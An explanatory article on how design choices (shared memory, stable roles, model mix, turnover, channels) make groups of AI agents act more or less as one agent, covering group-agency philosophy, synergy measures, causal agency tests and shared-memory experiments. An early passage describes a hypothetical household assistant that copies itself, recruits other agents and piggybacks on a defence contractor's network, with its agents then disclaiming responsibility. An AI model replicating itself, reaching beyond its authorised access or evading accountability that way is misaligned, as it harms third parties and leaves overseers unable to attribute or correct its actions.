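# How design choices make a group of AI agents act more or less like one agent

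## What it means for a group of agents to act as one

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model pursues a goal by choosing actions, such as editing a file, running a test or sending a message. Developers often run such agents in groups. For example, the commercial model Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, *How to Count AIs*, 2026).

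Take a team of four agents that writes software. A planner reads a request for a new feature and splits it into tasks. Two coders write the code. A reviewer runs the tests and either accepts the work or sends it back. All four work in one repository, the store that holds the project's code and notes. The customer sees only the finished feature and will probably talk about "the AI" that built it, in the singular. How apt the singular is depends a good deal on five choices that the team's builder makes:

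- What the members remember in common. The builder can give them a shared memory, meaning a store that several members can read or write and that outlasts a single session, or can let every member start each session blank.
- Whether each member keeps a stable identity. One reviewer can hold the job for months, with the same instructions and its own history, or any free agent can fill the role for an hour.
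- Which models the members run on. A homogeneous group runs on one model throughout. In a heterogeneous group, the reviewer might run on a different company's model from the coders.
- How often the members change. Turnover is the rate at which members leave, or at which the builder resets or replaces them.
- Who can affect whom. A channel is any route by which one member's output can affect another member. The repository is itself a channel: a coder that never sends a message still affects its colleague by changing a file they both use.

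Arbel and colleagues argue that the number of agents in a group matters in practice, because a penalty deters only if it falls on the entity whose goals led to the act. They imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection, and calls in agents built on other developers' models. Three months later, the FBI comes to the house because the home network has been piggybacking on a defence contractor's. Some of the agents no longer exist, and the rest insist that they stayed within their instructions. It is unclear whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen.

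Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, warn that several simple agents might inadvertently form a collective agent with goals that none of them has. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, list large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. *Just aware enough* (2026) points out that tests on individual drones reveal little about what a swarm can do. However, treating every collection of AI components as one agent may hide important differences.

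### Three senses of acting as one

Collective individuality is the degree to which a group is one unit rather than many. The phrase has three senses, and a group can be high in one and low in another.

In the first sense, agency, a group is one unit to the extent that we can explain what it does by ascribing goals and beliefs to the group. Suppose three members of the software team drop their tasks and start working on the login page. If the best explanation is that the team wants every test to pass and believes the login page is broken, the team is behaving as a group agent.

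Integration concerns synergy, which is researchers' term for information that a group's members carry jointly but no member carries alone. Suppose two coders each pick one of two data formats at random, and their program runs only if the formats match. Either choice alone leaves the chance that the program runs at 50%, but the two together determine whether it will run. Redundancy is the reverse, where several members each carry the same information. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) uses synergy to build a formal test of whether a group is a mere collection of agents or an integrated collective.

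In the selection sense, a group is one unit if a person or process copies or discards it as a whole. A company might save the whole software team (roles, instructions, notes) as a template, run fifty copies, keep the ten that finish the most features and delete the rest. The idea comes from evolutionary biology. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) describes how clusters of lower-level units can become subject to natural selection in their own right, which is how multicellular organisms arose. Arbel and colleagues expect competition to work similarly on companies that AI agents run, because those with bad internal governance would waste their money and computing power and die out.

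A group of identical agents can have some unity in one of the three senses and none in the other two. Suppose a thousand copies of one model, running in separate sessions, are each asked in the same words which password library to use, and all choose the same one. An observer could mistake the group for a single mind, but no copy affects another. One copy's answer is enough to predict the rest, so the group has plenty of redundancy and no synergy. Ascribing a goal to the group explains nothing more than ascribing that goal to each copy. The group does have some unity in the selection sense, since a developer who withdraws the model withdraws all thousand copies at once, but this unity comes from the shared model rather than from any arrangement of the copies.

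Being alike can prevent a group of agents from acting as one. In Riedl's experiments, groups of agents play a guessing game in which each member proposes a whole number and the sum has to match a hidden target. Members cannot see one another's guesses and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Suppose the target is 57 and a group's ten members always make the same guess. Their total is always a multiple of ten, so the group swings between 50 and 60 without ever hitting 57. To succeed, some members have to change their guesses while others keep theirs.

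The members of a group can also interact closely without giving the group a steady purpose. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) studied committees of language models that deliberate over several rounds. Across 12 policy scenarios, tiny differences at the start could lead to different conversations and different final decisions. These differences spread because the members depend on one another. But an observer who tried to predict the committee's decision by attributing a goal to it would often fail, so the committee looks stronger on integration than on agency.

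### List and Pettit's group agents

The best-known philosophical account of groups as agents is in Christian List and Philip Pettit's 2011 book *Group Agency*. It rests on a definition that List gives in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. An agent must have beliefs, meaning internal states that represent the world as being a certain way, and goals, meaning internal states that mark some outcomes as the ones to bring about. It must also be able to act on its surroundings to reach those goals, given those beliefs. The definition does not require a brain, and List suggests viewing group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on social rather than electronic hardware.

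The software team could meet all three conditions. Its list of open bugs can serve as its beliefs and the specification as its goal, and it acts when it changes the code. If one coder privately suspects a bug that is not on the list, the team does not yet believe the bug exists, because nothing the team does depends on that suspicion.

Most collections of people are not group agents. The pedestrians on a street, for example, lack an organisational structure for forming collective judgments, according to *Collective Wisdom*, an essay on the theory of judgment aggregation. Such a structure could be a voting procedure, a deliberation protocol or another way of issuing a joint report. List also excludes workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good. They act together and may even share intentions, but the agency stays with the individuals. On List's view, even bitter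 disagreement among members about a group's direction does not count against its agency, so long as ascribing agency remains indispensable for explaining what the group does.

### The discursive dilemma

List and Pettit's central argument starts from the fact that when a group forms its judgments by having members vote on each question, those judgments can be inconsistent even if each member's own judgments are consistent.

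Suppose the two coders and the reviewer must decide whether to release a piece of code. The rule is to release it only if it is correct (call this *p*) and fast enough (*q*).

| | *p*: correct? | *q*: fast enough? | *p and q*: release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder | yes | yes | yes |
| Second coder | yes | no | no |
| Reviewer | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 | no, 2 to 1 |

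Each member's row is consistent, but the bottom row is not, because the group holds that the code is correct, that it is fast enough, and that it is not both. This is the discursive dilemma. A group in this position cannot act sensibly on its own judgments. It would assure the customer that the code meets both requirements, then withhold it for failing to meet both.

To become consistent, the group has to overrule a majority somewhere. If it votes only on the premises, *p* and *q*, and derives the conclusion, it releases code that two of its three members would hold back. If it votes on the conclusion instead, it holds the code back but must deny *p* or deny *q*, though a majority accepts each. Letting one member decide everything also restores consistency, but then the group's view is just that member's view.

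With more premises, a group can reach a conclusion that none of its members holds. If there is a third requirement, that the code be secure, and each member doubts a different one of the three, every requirement still passes by 2 to 1. A group that votes on premises therefore releases the code, although all three members think it should not be released.

Majority voting is not the only procedure that can produce inconsistent group judgments. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) discuss their general theorem that no aggregation procedure can meet certain minimal conditions and always produce consistent group judgments. Roughly, the procedure must accept any consistent set of member opinions, give all members equal weight and apply the same rule to every proposition. List later summarized the result as showing that a rational group's view on a question cannot, in general,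 be a function of the members' views on that question alone. The members' views across propositions, taken together, still determine the group's views.

If three members each settle *p* and *q* by independent coin tosses, 6 of the 64 equally likely combinations produce the dilemma, a little under one in ten. The dilemma never arises if all three always judge alike. The theory therefore gives a group most reason to form a view of its own when its members differ, which is the opposite of what one might expect if unity meant sameness.

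*Must Group Agents Be Rational?* (2012), a critical notice of the 2011 book, describes judgement aggregation as central to the book's analysis of group agency. But the arithmetic of combining votes does not by itself prove that any group has a mind of its own. A group may remain inconsistent. If it adopts a repair, such as voting only on the premises, anyone who knows the rule and the members' votes can work out the verdict without mentioning the group's beliefs.

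### The behavioural view and the sceptical view

Jørgensen and colleagues take a purely behavioural view, on which a group counts as a collective agent if one can successfully predict what it does by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed, regardless of how it forms its judgments. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who defined an intentional system as anything whose behaviour one can usefully predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it.

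Jørgensen and colleagues' simplest example is the actor-critic algorithm, a standard design in reinforcement learning, which trains programs by reward. The actor chooses actions to get a high score from the critic, and the critic tries only to predict the reward accurately. Neither component aims at the reward itself, yet the pair behaves as a single agent that does. The researchers prove that this single-agent description is a faithful simplification of the two-part one.

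They also show that the rule for combining members' wishes affects how well a group can be described as one agent. In a simulation, 1,000 citizens divided among five countries voted on how much to pollute, and the researchers then altered the citizens' preferences. Treating each country as one agent cut the error in predicting the new pollution levels by 95 per cent under a rule that charges voters for the costs they impose on others, and by 89 per cent when the median vote won. When a randomly drawn citizen decided for everyone, the prediction was 9 per cent worse than assuming that nothing had changed. The simulation is a proof of concept with deliberately simple assumptions, but it helps make sense of the claim that agency comes in degrees.

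The behavioural test is too easy to pass, because even a stone behaves exactly like an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore require a non-trivial agent to change its behaviour in at least some different circumstances. List has a more fundamental reservation. On List's view, that people can interpret something as an agent is good evidence that it is one, but being an agent means actually having beliefs, goals and the capacity to act. The software team can be checked against both standards, since much of what would count as its beliefs and goals is in files that anyone with access can read.

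Sceptics think both views take a figure of speech too seriously. To them, saying that Microsoft intends to raise its profits is shorthand for saying that its managers, directors or shareholders intend it. *Attitude Aggregation for Democratically Structured Groups* uses List and Pettit's taxonomy, which separates sceptics who regard all such talk as metaphor from those who think people sometimes mean it literally and are then mistaken. Spiegel's *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (2026) contrasts group agency with an account, based on the anthropologist Michael Tomasello's work, in which individuals synchronise their intentions.

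List answers the sceptic by arguing that we cannot make sense of how some organised groups behave without ascribing agency to them. Economists, for example, model firms as rational actors, and scholars of international relations do the same with states. If we need a property to explain how something behaves, we have a provisional reason to believe the thing really has it, just as we believe in gravity because we need it to explain how objects move.

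The question is then whether the group-level explanation is "indispensable", and sceptics have a stronger case with groups of AI agents than with firms. A builder can often record every message and action, and so may be able to explain each event member by member. The group-level explanation is still needed if it keeps working when the member-level one fails. If the builder replaces both coders with agents on another model, for example, the team may carry on towards the same goal and work around the same known bugs. "The team believes the login page is broken" would still be true, but an account of what the old coders were thinking would no longer explain what the team does.

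### Performance, agreement and consciousness

A group can perform well without being one unit in any of the three senses. The Condorcet jury theorem, the starting point of *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), holds that if each voter is right more often than not and their errors are independent, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. For example, if three independent voters are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time, even if they never communicate. The gain depends on their independence, and agents with a shared training history tend to make the same mistakes. If all three always err together, the majority is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as each voter alone.

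Agreement is also poor evidence that a group is acting as one. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) compared the majority position in groups of discussing agents with the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly. The two usually matched, even when the agents had started with different evidence and positions. Agents could also settle on a coherent shared conclusion after its factual basis had weakened. Such consensus may come more from the model the agents share than from their discussion.

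Whether a group is conscious is a separate question from whether it acts as one agent. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) argues that a swarm's ability to solve problems, retain information and divide its labour does not establish that it is a conscious unit. *What is it like to be a group agent?* (List, 2016) approaches the question through integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that uses "integration" in a different sense from the one above. Synergy between ten guesses in a number game is a statistical property of the guesses, and does not show whether the group, or any member of it, experiences anything.

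## How to measure whether a group acts as one

A group can produce good results and unanimous answers without acting as one, so researchers have looked for more direct measures. Riedl measures integration by comparing how well the state of the whole group predicts the group's future with how well the members' separate states predict it. Jørgensen and colleagues propose testing for agency by checking whether a model with a single goal-directed decision-maker correctly predicts how the group responds when something changes. Researchers don't need such a measure for the selection sense, because they can look up who copied or deleted a group.

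### The synergy score

Mutual information is the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. A witness who always reports the toss correctly removes all of it, so the report and the toss share one bit. A guess made without looking shares zero bits with the toss, and a report that is right nine times in ten shares about 0.53.

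The score, S, is a subtraction:

S = I(V now; V next) − [I(member 1 now; V next) + … + I(member n now; V next)]

Here I stands for mutual information, and V is a quantity describing the whole group. The first term measures how well V predicts its own next value. The bracket adds up how well each member's state alone predicts that value. If S is positive, V predicts its next value better than the members' separate contributions can account for. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues introduced the score in *Reconciling emergences* (2020) and tried it on simulated bird flocks and recordings from a monkey's brain.

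In Riedl's guessing game, V is the gap between the group's total and the hidden target. A member's state is the distance between its guess and an equal share of the target. With ten members and a target of 57, an equal share is 5.7, so a guess of 8 counts as 2.3 too high.

Suppose two members each hold a random bit, 0 or 1, and V is the exclusive-or of the two, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Each round, the members draw new bits at random from the pairs that keep V the same. If they hold 0 and 1 now, they are equally likely to hold 0 and 1 or 1 and 0 next round. The current V predicts the next V perfectly, which gives 1 bit of information. One member's bit alone gives 0 bits, because the next V is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The score is therefore S = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

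Now let V be a random bit that persists, and let both members copy it. V still predicts itself perfectly, but each member also predicts V perfectly, so S = 1 − 2 = −1. With ten copying members, S would be −9.

Members in lockstep can therefore look unified and still score below zero, because any one of them is enough to predict the group. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, separate two ideas that the word "integration" tends to blur: oneness, which is redundancy, and cooperation, which is synergy. Parts that are perfectly synchronised, they argue, can supply only redundant information. (This concerns what the parts are doing at a given moment. Ten agents can run on one model and still make ten different guesses.)

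### Why a negative score settles nothing

A positive score is enough to establish synergy as Rosas and colleagues define it, but a negative score is inconclusive because redundancy can hide synergy.

Suppose three members each hold a private bit and a copy of one shared bit. V consists of the shared bit and the parity of the private bits (whether the number of 1s is odd or even). Both persist while the private bits keep changing, so V predicts itself perfectly, which gives 2 bits. Each member's state predicts the shared bit but does not help predict the parity, which gives 1 bit per member. So S = 2 − 3 = −1, the same as for the copying pair, even though these three members together carry one bit that no single member has.

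The formula double-counts shared information, subtracting the shared bit three times instead of once. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) propose a series of corrections in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*. The simplest correction estimates the information that all n members share and adds it back n − 1 times.

| Group | Information carried only jointly | S | S after the simplest correction |
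|---|---|---|---|
| Two members, V is the exclusive-or of their bits | 1 bit | 1 | 1 |
| Two members that copy V | none | −1 | 0 |
| Three members with private bits and a shared bit | 1 bit | −1 | 1 |

The problem also shows up outside toy cases. Rosas and colleagues simulated flocks of ten birds, with the flock's centre as V. Flocks that kept forming and breaking up scored above zero, but a tight flock circling in formation did not. When Sas and colleagues repeated the simulation, the tight flock averaged −1.39, which rose to 0.66 after the simplest correction. For real schools of ten fish, the average rose from −0.01 to 0.98. A similar pattern appears in *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025), where the score of a system with only two parts fell as the interaction between them grew stronger, and turned negative once they were cohesive enough.

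A low uncorrected score is weak evidence against integration in AI agents that share a model and instructions, because they are more likely than a random collection of programs to resemble the tight flock.

A weakness of the corrected score is that it depends on how researchers choose to estimate shared information. A common rule uses the amount held by the least informative member. Riedl and Rosas note that this is an upper bound and can be above zero even when the members are unrelated. Because the correction adds shared information back, an overestimate makes the score too high. The degree of correction can also change how groups rank. Sas and colleagues found that the tight flock scored above the looser one with the full series of corrections, but below it with none.

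### Choosing what to measure

The score depends heavily on V, which the theory does not specify. Riedl and Rosas say the same of the parts, the timescale and the rule for estimating redundancy. For the software team, V might be the number of failing tests, the number of finished features or the length of the code, and each could give a different score.

A badly chosen V can even produce synergy between members that never interact. Suppose two members each toss a coin once and keep the result for good, and V is the exclusive-or of their results. V never changes, so its current value predicts its future value perfectly, but neither result alone gives any information about it. Measured across many such pairs, S is 1 bit, the same as for the pair that redrew its bits together. For the same members, S is 0 if V is instead the first member's result.

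Riedl partly avoids the problem by choosing a V that the members are trying to affect, since their task is to bring the group's error to zero. A further check uses the first principal component of the guesses, roughly the single pattern that accounts for most of their variation. A pairwise test needs no V. It estimates how much information two members' current states together provide about what both will do next that neither state provides alone.

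The pairwise test can also find synergy where there is none. For the two strangers with their fixed coin tosses, the present pair of results predicts the future pair perfectly. That prediction is worth 2 bits, 1 from each member, so there should be no synergy. But both of the rules that Riedl uses to estimate redundancy count 1 bit as shared, and the total then comes to 2 bits only if there is also 1 bit of synergy. Riedl describes one of these rules as conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy, but with everything else fixed, a higher estimate of redundancy means a higher estimate of synergy.

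### The two shuffling tests

Estimates of mutual information are also too high when there are few rounds. If you toss two unrelated coins ten times each, the two lists of results will nearly always show some association by luck. The error grows with the number of categories, so Riedl reduces each guess to "high" or "low", and then compares the real record with scrambled versions of it.

The record can be laid out as a table with a row for each round and a column for each member. One test randomly shuffles the guesses within each row, so the third member's guess might end up in the eighth member's column. This leaves V and the group's total in each round unchanged, but removes any steady difference between members, such as one who always guesses low. If the real record scores higher than the shuffled ones, it matters who made which guess.

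The other test, as Riedl's main text describes it, shifts members' records in time so that each member keeps its own habits but its moves no longer line up with the others'. If the real record still scores higher than the shifted one, the members were probably adjusting to one another, or at least to the same events. The appendix instead describes cutting the table into blocks of rounds and shuffling the blocks, moving all the members' columns together.

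These procedures can give different results for the strangers with their coins if each stranger tosses again once in a while, so that the records vary. Shifting one stranger's record against the other's keeps the persistence in each, so the scrambled records should score about as high as the real one, revealing the false alarm. Shuffling blocks also breaks up the persistence, so the real record can score higher than the scrambled ones even though the strangers never affected each other. Riedl guards against this by first removing any steady trend from each member's guesses. Another check subtracts the behaviour of simulated players who mechanically follow the "too high" and "too low" feedback.

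These safeguards help, but the results still depend on which ones are used. In one check, Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two and applied the pairwise test. With steady trends removed, groups in two of the three experimental conditions passed. With the simulated players' behaviour subtracted, only groups in the remaining condition passed.

The score is also not very informative about a single group. In the main analysis, only about 3.5 per cent of groups had a score that was significant on its own at the 5 per cent level, no more than expected by chance. The evidence for synergy comes from pooling hundreds of groups, because many weak results in the same direction can add up to a strong one. A company with one software team and a few weeks of records cannot pool results this way.

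Larger groups are even harder to measure. According to Riedl and Rosas, fully working out which variables carry which information becomes intractable at six or more variables, because the number of terms grows faster than exponentially. Researchers instead use S, or analyze only pairs and triplets, and may miss information that only a larger subset carries.

### Replacing many decision-makers with one

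Rosas and colleagues measure what they call "causal emergence". This can be done from observations alone, without intervening in the group, but then "causal" means only that one thing helps to predict another. Jørgensen and colleagues start from intervention instead, because having a goal partly means being disposed to act differently if circumstances change, and a record of what a group did cannot by itself show what it would have done.

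Applied to the software team, their test compares two models. In the detailed model, the planner, the coders and the reviewer each have a policy, which is a rule that determines what the member does based on what it observes. The simpler model has one decision-maker, "the team", with one goal. A translation maps events in the detailed model to events in the simple one, and does the same for interventions, such as halving the time available or doubling the payment for speed. The team is a collective agent, relative to that goal, if the simple model gives the right outcome for every intervention that has a translation.

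Under the basic definition used here, a goal-directed decision-maker must, in every setting, choose a policy that maximises its expected utility given everything else in the model.

### The actor and the critic

The actor-critic algorithm illustrates the test. In this algorithm, an actor seeks a high score from a critic, and the critic tries to predict the reward. Suppose the actor can go left or right. Going left leads to a green room 80 per cent of the time, and going right leads there 30 per cent of the time. Otherwise the actor ends up in a red room. The green room gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the red room with probability 0.1.

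The critic calculates an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for going left and 0.34 for going right. The actor picks the action with the higher expected reward, so it goes left. An agent that wanted the reward would also go left, but so would a machine that always goes left.

If the rewards are swapped so that the red room gives a reward with probability 0.9, the critic's predictions change to 0.26 for left and 0.66 for right, and the actor switches to right. The single reward-seeking agent would also switch, but the machine that always goes left would not. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a one-step version with two actions and two states, the actor and critic together match the single agent under any change to the rewards or to where the actions lead.

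The result resolves a puzzle about incentives. The actor and critic together plainly behave as though they have an incentive to influence which room they end up in, but a standard method for reading incentives off a causal diagram suggests that neither has one. Earlier researchers had suggested drawing the pair as a single agent, but had not shown why this was justified.

The match depends on which interventions are on the list. If someone tampers with the critic so that it always overrates going right, the actor will go right regardless of the rewards in the rooms. The simple model cannot represent this change because it contains no critic. The pair therefore counts as one reward-seeking agent only as long as the critic works properly.

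### A shared goal is not enough

A group can fail the test even if its members all want the same thing. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example, adapted here to two coders who must each choose an old or a new data format. Each coder gets a payoff of 1 if both choose the old format, 2 if both choose the new one, and 0 if their choices differ.

Two coders each choose between an old format and a better new one. A single agent making both choices would always pick the new format. But two coders who each make the best choice given what the other is doing can get stuck on the old one, because whoever switches alone breaks the program. The one-agent model fails here because it predicts only the new format, when staying on the old one is also a stable outcome.

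If each coder instead assumes the other will adapt, both pick the new format and the one-agent model succeeds. The coders have the same goal in both cases, so whether they form a collective agent depends on how they reason about each other.

### The voting simulation

A simple model can also be nearly right, as in the pollution vote that Jørgensen and colleagues simulated. Each of the 1,000 citizens in the five countries benefits from pollution at home, with diminishing returns, and is harmed by total world pollution. The researchers lowered citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might.

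The simple model treats each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form as a citizen's. A neural network learned from 1,000 examples to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in countries' preferences. The researchers then tested how well the model predicted pollution levels after 500 new interventions, compared with a baseline that assumed no change.

| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
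|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting charges voters for the losses they impose on others, which gives them a reason to report their preferences honestly. The country then chooses the level with the greatest total benefit. This case is close to a calibration check. Adding up the citizens' utilities gives a function of exactly the form the simple model assumes, so treating a country as one agent is exactly right. The remaining 5 per cent of the error comes from the network's imperfect learning, not from disunity in the countries.

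The median vote is more informative because nothing guaranteed that a country would behave like one agent with that kind of utility function, yet it very nearly did.

The random dictator result is harder to interpret. A randomly chosen citizen decides, so even the baseline error is almost four times as large as under the other rules. Much of the failure may come from this lottery, because no model that predicts a single level of pollution can account for its outcome. Still, the network found no fixed set of national preferences that explains what these countries do.

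### When a group cannot be a collective agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction, their Proposition 16. It concerns a simple model that matches a detailed one, where every intervention in the simple model has a counterpart in the detailed one. The decision-maker in the simple model cannot be a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

1. The simple model keeps apart all the differences in what the members observe when they decide.
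2. Each member's policy stays the same whatever happens to any other part of the system, including the other members' policies, the environment and the payoffs.

The proof is that a non-trivial agent must change its policy in at least some circumstances, and the group's policy consists of its members' policies, so it can't change unless at least one of theirs does.

Without Condition 1, a group could seem to change its behaviour when it hasn't. Suppose a reviewer always rejects code with security flaws and always accepts code with untidy formatting, and the simple model records both kinds as "faulty". If security flaws become more common, the group will seem to have become stricter about faulty code, although the reviewer's rule hasn't changed.

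The proposition needs condition 2, because members whose policies do not respond to one another's can still form a collective agent. Suppose two coders work on unrelated projects, and each takes whichever task pays more in its own project. Neither responds to the other, but a single agent that wanted to maximise their combined pay would choose the same tasks and change them on the same occasions, so the coders pass the test. The proposition does not rule this out, because the coders' policies respond to the payoffs and condition 2 therefore does not hold.

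The example also shows a limit of the test, which requires the one-agent model to be accurate but not to explain anything that separate models of the two coders would miss. Under List's stricter standard, the group-level explanation must be indispensable, so the two coders would not be a group agent.

### What is a policy when the weights are frozen?

Applying the proposition to language models requires deciding what counts as a policy. Developers usually freeze a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, before they deploy it. But the model's behaviour still depends on its input, including its instructions, its notes and messages from other agents.

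One option is to treat the weights as the policy and everything a member reads as an observation. Then no member's policy ever changes, and the proposition seems to rule out collective agency for every group of frozen models. But condition 1 then requires the simple model to preserve every difference in what the members read, down to the wording of each message. If it summarises several pages of notes as "eleven open bugs", the condition fails and the proposition no longer applies. A model that never summarises would hardly be simpler than the one it replaces.

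The alternative is to count standing instructions and notes as part of the policy and only the task at hand as an observation. Suppose the reviewer writes "reject any change that comes without a test" in a file that both coders consult before every task. The coders' policies have then changed, though their weights have not. This definition seems more useful, because the note affects every later task in much the same way as retraining would. The proposition can then cover members that start every session with the same fixed instructions and no memory of earlier sessions, but not members that rewrite one another's notes.

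Jørgensen and colleagues hope that such results could help with AI debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can spot errors. The method is much less safe if the debaters are in effect one agent. But to use Proposition 16 as an assurance, a developer would have to show that the debaters' policies stay fixed under every relevant change, which is hard to show for systems that adapt to their situation.

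### Goals that fit anything

To apply the causal test, one must specify a goal, and any behaviour fits some goal. The requirement that a non-trivial agent sometimes change its behaviour excludes a stone but little else. A thermostat meets it, and so does a group whose goal somebody invented afterwards to match each thing the group did.

The voting simulation suggests a better safeguard. The researchers fixed the form of the countries' utility functions in advance and judged the model on interventions that had not been used to fit it. Correctly predicting the effects of ten new interventions is much stronger evidence for a proposed goal than explaining the effects of a hundred old ones. For the software team, an investigator could write down "the team wants every test to pass, using as little computing time as possible", derive predictions, and only then break the login page or cut the budget.

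The test is also limited because the models describe only settled states, where each member's policy already fits the others'. They do not cover how the members got there, or groups that never settle. In a team that revises its notes every hour, the policies may change again before anyone has finished measuring the effect of an intervention.

### Use on real systems

There is little evidence so far on how either measure performs on deployed systems. Riedl tested groups of language models on only one task, the number game. Jørgensen and colleagues used a small reinforcement-learning example and simulated voters. They discuss language-model agents only as a possible application.

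The two measures can also disagree about the same group, so a high result on one is no substitute for a high result on the other. The pair that redraws its bits while preserving their exclusive-or scores 1, but if it does this regardless of circumstances, it is at most a trivial agent. Two identical robots that always move together to whichever task has the higher reward would score below zero if V is the task they are on, yet treating them as one decision-maker predicts their behavior perfectly.

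Unlike a firm or a country, a group of AI agents can often be copied. A builder can save the software team's whole state, start twenty copies from it, and change one thing in each, such as the deadline, the budget, or the model behind one of the coders. This would produce the many comparable records needed for the synergy score and allow the causal test to use real interventions instead of simulated ones. Language models behave somewhat randomly, so the builder would also have to run several unchanged copies to see how much they diverge on their own.

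## Persistent shared memory

Shared memory lets a group hold a belief for longer than any of its members does. Suppose the reviewer in the software team finds that the payment tests fail whenever two of them run at once, and writes this in the repository's notes. Three weeks later, a coder reads the note and runs the tests one at a time. By then the reviewer's session has ended, and the builder may even have replaced the reviewer, but the team still acts on the discovery.

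Persistent shared memory mainly helps a group become a single agent, because a lasting record of bugs and plans can serve as the group's beliefs and goals. Its effect on integration is less predictable, because members who read one another's notes come to depend on one another but can also become more alike if they all read the same notes.

### From a record to a change in behaviour

Shared memory works only if one agent writes a record, the store keeps it where others can reach it, and another agent loads it and acts differently as a result. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when some of these steps fail.

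In each run, four agents worked at the same time on short arithmetic tasks, with access to a small store of named values. Two of the tasks were halves of one problem. In one run, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and another had to add up the digits of 659838, which gives 39. Both had to report the product, 1,326, but neither had the other's number. The instructions described the store as a place to save intermediate work and never mentioned other agents.

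Both agents looked in the store and found it empty. Each saved its own half, looked again, read the new entry and submitted 1,326.

The researchers then varied two things: whether the agents shared one store or had private ones, and whether the instructions told them to check the store again before submitting. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with 50 runs per condition:

| Store | Told to check again? | Runs where one of the pair wrote to the store | Runs where an agent read another's entry | Runs where both gave the right answer |
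|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Yes | 50 | 50 | 49 |
| Shared | No | 28 | 1 | 1 |
| Private | Yes | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Agents with private stores wrote in just as many runs and used the store more, but their partner's half never arrived.

The middle row shows the effect of an archive that nobody reloads. In 28 runs, at least one of the two agents wrote something to the shared store. But the agents had checked the store only once, at the start, when it was still empty, so almost none of them saw the entry. The group was no more integrated than it would have been without a store.

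Other models failed at the writing step, though they could use information already in the store. With Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the pair wrote nothing in 100 runs and never found the answer. When the researchers put both halves in the store beforehand, the same model succeeded in all 50 runs. With the same change, Claude Sonnet 5 went from 0 successes in 50 runs to 48.

Loading a record doesn't always change an agent's behaviour. In the run described above, the other two agents each had to find a term in a number sequence, and both saved their answers under the same name. One of them looked up its entry and found the other's answer, 77. It noted that this was wrong for its own task and submitted the correct answer, 52.

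A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description, without access to the original system. In that version, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 47 runs with the shared store and the reminder, and in none without either one. But the size of the effect depends on the wording. When the researcher also wrote new tasks and instructions, the model succeeded in only 13 of 50 runs. The store lasted for only one run, so the experiment tests sharing rather than persistence.

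Persistence makes the loading step harder, because a member starting a new session has no reason to look for a record it doesn't know exists, so many builders have the software insert certain files into every member's input automatically. One can test whether a store integrates a team by changing an entry and seeing whether any member's behaviour changes. Deleting ten thousand old meeting notes will make no difference if no instruction or search ever brings them to a member's attention.

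### Moltbook

A shared memory can be large and heavily used and still have little effect on the agents that read it. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, seems to be an example. It works much like Reddit, with posts, comments and votes in topic-based communities. It counts as a shared memory because it keeps the posts, which any agent can write and any other agent can load. Most of its agents have other jobs, such as personal assistant or coding agent, and *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) compares them to programmers who visit the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow alongside their work.

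*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 361,605 posts and 2.8 million comments by 47,379 agents over 23 days. The researchers used automated tools to sort the text by topic and emotion and to measure how closely each comment matched the post it answered. The conversations were shallow, with 94.7 per cent of comments replying directly to a post rather than to another comment. An estimated 62.3 per cent of comments had little substance, meaning they were stock phrases, promotion or text that fitted no topic.

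To find out why, the researchers inspected OpenClaw, the software that most Moltbook agents run on. Each post or comment comes from a single run of a language model on a new input that OpenClaw assembles. For one representative agent, called Corvus, about 25,300 tokens (word fragments) of this input were fixed material, such as instructions, tool descriptions and files describing the agent's identity. A typical post of 200 tokens made up less than 1 per cent of the input.

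OpenClaw has three levels of memory:

- Session context, which the software discards after each cycle.
- Daily files, which contain only what the agent chooses to write down.
- A curated long-term file, which OpenClaw loads into later inputs.

An agent on Moltbook keeps what it reads only in its session context. It wakes every 30 minutes to four hours, reads the feed, replies, and begins the next cycle with no memory of the site. Dube and colleagues conclude that individual agents lack a lasting social memory, and that what looks like social learning may just be a reaction to the current input. They add that the site as a whole still evolves, because agents keep reading and rewriting a shared stream of text.

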